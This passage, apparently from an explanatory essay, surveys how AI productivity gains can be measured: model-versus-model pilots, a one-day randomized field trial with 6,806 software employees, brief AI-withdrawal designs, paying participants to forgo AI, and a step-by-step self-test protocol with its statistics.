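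The remaining alternative is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this while letting everyone use AI. The pilot randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

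Enthusiasts have little reason to refuse such a trial, but it measures only the gain from one model to the next. Researchers could in principle chain these comparisons back to a tool that has been compared with working without AI. If experts worked 1.1 times as fast with that tool, 1.3 times as fast again with its successor and 1.8 times as fast again with the next one, the total gain would be about 2.6 times. But errors multiply too, so if each figure is 20% too high, the total is 73% too high.

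Comparing tools is more useful to a buyer who has already decided to use AI. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026) describes a registered trial at a large company that compares custom-built agents, a centrally developed agent and the standard Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The most ambitious trial registered in 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), does have a group without AI. In a one-day experiment in August, it randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to groups. Those with coding jobs got either no AI, GitHub Copilot with only Claude Haiku, or Copilot with Haiku and two stronger Claude models. Each person had two blocks of three and a half hours, each with seven programming tasks. Tests hidden from participants graded the code.

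The design deals well with several problems that hurt earlier trials. The company removed everyone's usual AI tools without warning, and people learned which group they were in only when they logged in, so nobody could stay away because of their assignment. The tasks came from an internal application whose code had never been online. In one of the two blocks, participants had to work out the requirements by interviewing a non-technical person, as programmers often do at work. The researchers also measured coding knowledge and experience beforehand and preregistered the prediction that AI helps people more when they have more of both.

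The trial can't settle the whole question, though. It lasted a day and used software the participants didn't know. Passing tests also doesn't show that code will be easy to maintain or worth having. The researchers dropped any task that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, so the trial may understate how much AI helps with ordinary work. Only 307 people in the group without AI were on the company's track for technical authorities and leaders. If about 5,000 of the 6,806 attended, as the researchers expected, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations in a block's score for these experts, which is enough to find a substantial benefit but not a small one.

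### Results that are out of date on arrival

Critics of long trials say the tool will be obsolete by the time the results appear. A study that runs for a year and takes six months to write up describes models that are up to 18 months old. In the past 18 months, coding agents went from slowing some experts down to being tools many of them refuse to work without.

Researchers could keep the results current by continuing the trial, adding new tasks every month under the same rules and publishing an average for the latest six months. At 200 tasks a month, each average would cover 1,200 tasks, enough to detect a difference of about 13% if σ is 0.8. The results would lag by a few months instead of a year and a half. Changes over time would still be hard to interpret, because the participants would also get better at using AI.

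Researchers could also take AI away often but briefly, with each participant working without it for one randomly chosen week in eight. If AI raises output by 20%, participants would lose only about 2% of their output over the year, so enthusiasts may agree to take part.

Studies that take AI away for a short time can exaggerate the productivity gain, because people put off work until they have AI again. Suppose someone normally finishes 10 jobs a week with AI. They finish 6 in a week without it and 12 the week after, because they had postponed 2. The gain looks like 67% (10 / 6), but it is 25% (10 / 8) if the 2 postponed jobs count towards the week without AI. Researchers therefore have to track the following week as well.

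People may also get worse at working without AI, which would make AI look more useful every year even if the tools did not improve. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes regular periods without AI to measure this loss of skill, but the method has so far been tried only in a computer simulation. A control group that rarely uses AI would help separate the effect of lost skill from that of better tools, if researchers can still find such a group.

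The most direct way to include people who refuse to give up AI in a study is to pay them what they ask. In METR's survey, people said how much salary they would give up to keep AI, but the choice was hypothetical. METR suggests actually removing access with some probability, and also asking employers, since they get most of the benefit of an employee's extra output.

Economists have a standard way to get honest answers about how much something is worth to people. Each person names the lowest payment they would accept to go without AI for a month, and a computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as their price, they give up AI and receive the full offer. Otherwise they keep AI and receive no money. Someone whose true price is $2,000 has no reason to ask for $4,000, because they would miss out on an offer of $3,000.

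The price alone doesn't measure productivity, because it also reflects how much easier or more pleasant AI makes the work. But because the offers are random, chance decides who goes without AI among people who named the same price, so researchers can compare their output fairly. They could then see whether the people who demand the most also lose the most without AI. Paying 100 people $5,000 each would cost $500,000, and METR notes that such trials may get more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

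*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* says researchers are unlikely ever to repeat measurements of people working without AI. That is too pessimistic, since Bennett and colleagues had assigned 849 people to work without it a month earlier. But they needed an employer willing to switch the tools off, and few employers would do that for a year.

### A small test to run at work

An individual can test a large claim about AI in about a month:

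1. List 40 real tasks of between half an hour and three hours. For each, write down how long it should take without AI and what counts as finished.
2. Put similar tasks in pairs, and flip a coin to decide which one in each pair may use AI. Don't swap or drop tasks afterwards.
3. Time everything, including writing prompts, checking, revisions and any waiting that can't go to other work. Keep adding repair time for three months.
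4. Ask a colleague who doesn't know which tasks involved AI to grade the results.
5. Take the logarithm of each time and subtract the average without AI from the average with it. Raising *e* to the power of that difference gives the time with AI as a fraction of the time without it.

If pairing reduces σ to 0.6, a test with 20 tasks in each group can reliably detect a time saving of about 40%. It is too small to detect a saving of 10%, but it can still refute a big claim. If tasks in the test take 15% less time with AI, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% less to 23% more. That doesn't show that AI helps at all, but it is strong evidence against a doubling of speed on those tasks.

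A firm can get better evidence by pooling the results of 50 people, or by randomly choosing which teams get a new tool first. It should decide beforehand what to count and when to stop. It should also promise not to use the results in performance reviews, because otherwise people will work to improve the numbers.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows what a small test can achieve. Five of its co-authors tried to reproduce the results of 20 research papers, with random assignment determining when they could use an AI agent. They were faster with the agent by a statistically significant margin. But they were testing their own idea, so they may have unintentionally tried harder with AI. They published detailed session logs to help others check for this. The test also had no answer key, so they couldn't tell whether the reproductions made with AI were more accurate.

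Someone who tests themselves has the same bias and usually has no logs. The result also applies only to that person, those tasks and the model they used at the time. Because the list of tasks is fixed in advance, the test leaves out extra work the person would take on only because AI made it easy. To find out whether that work is worth anything, they would have to ask whoever pays for it.
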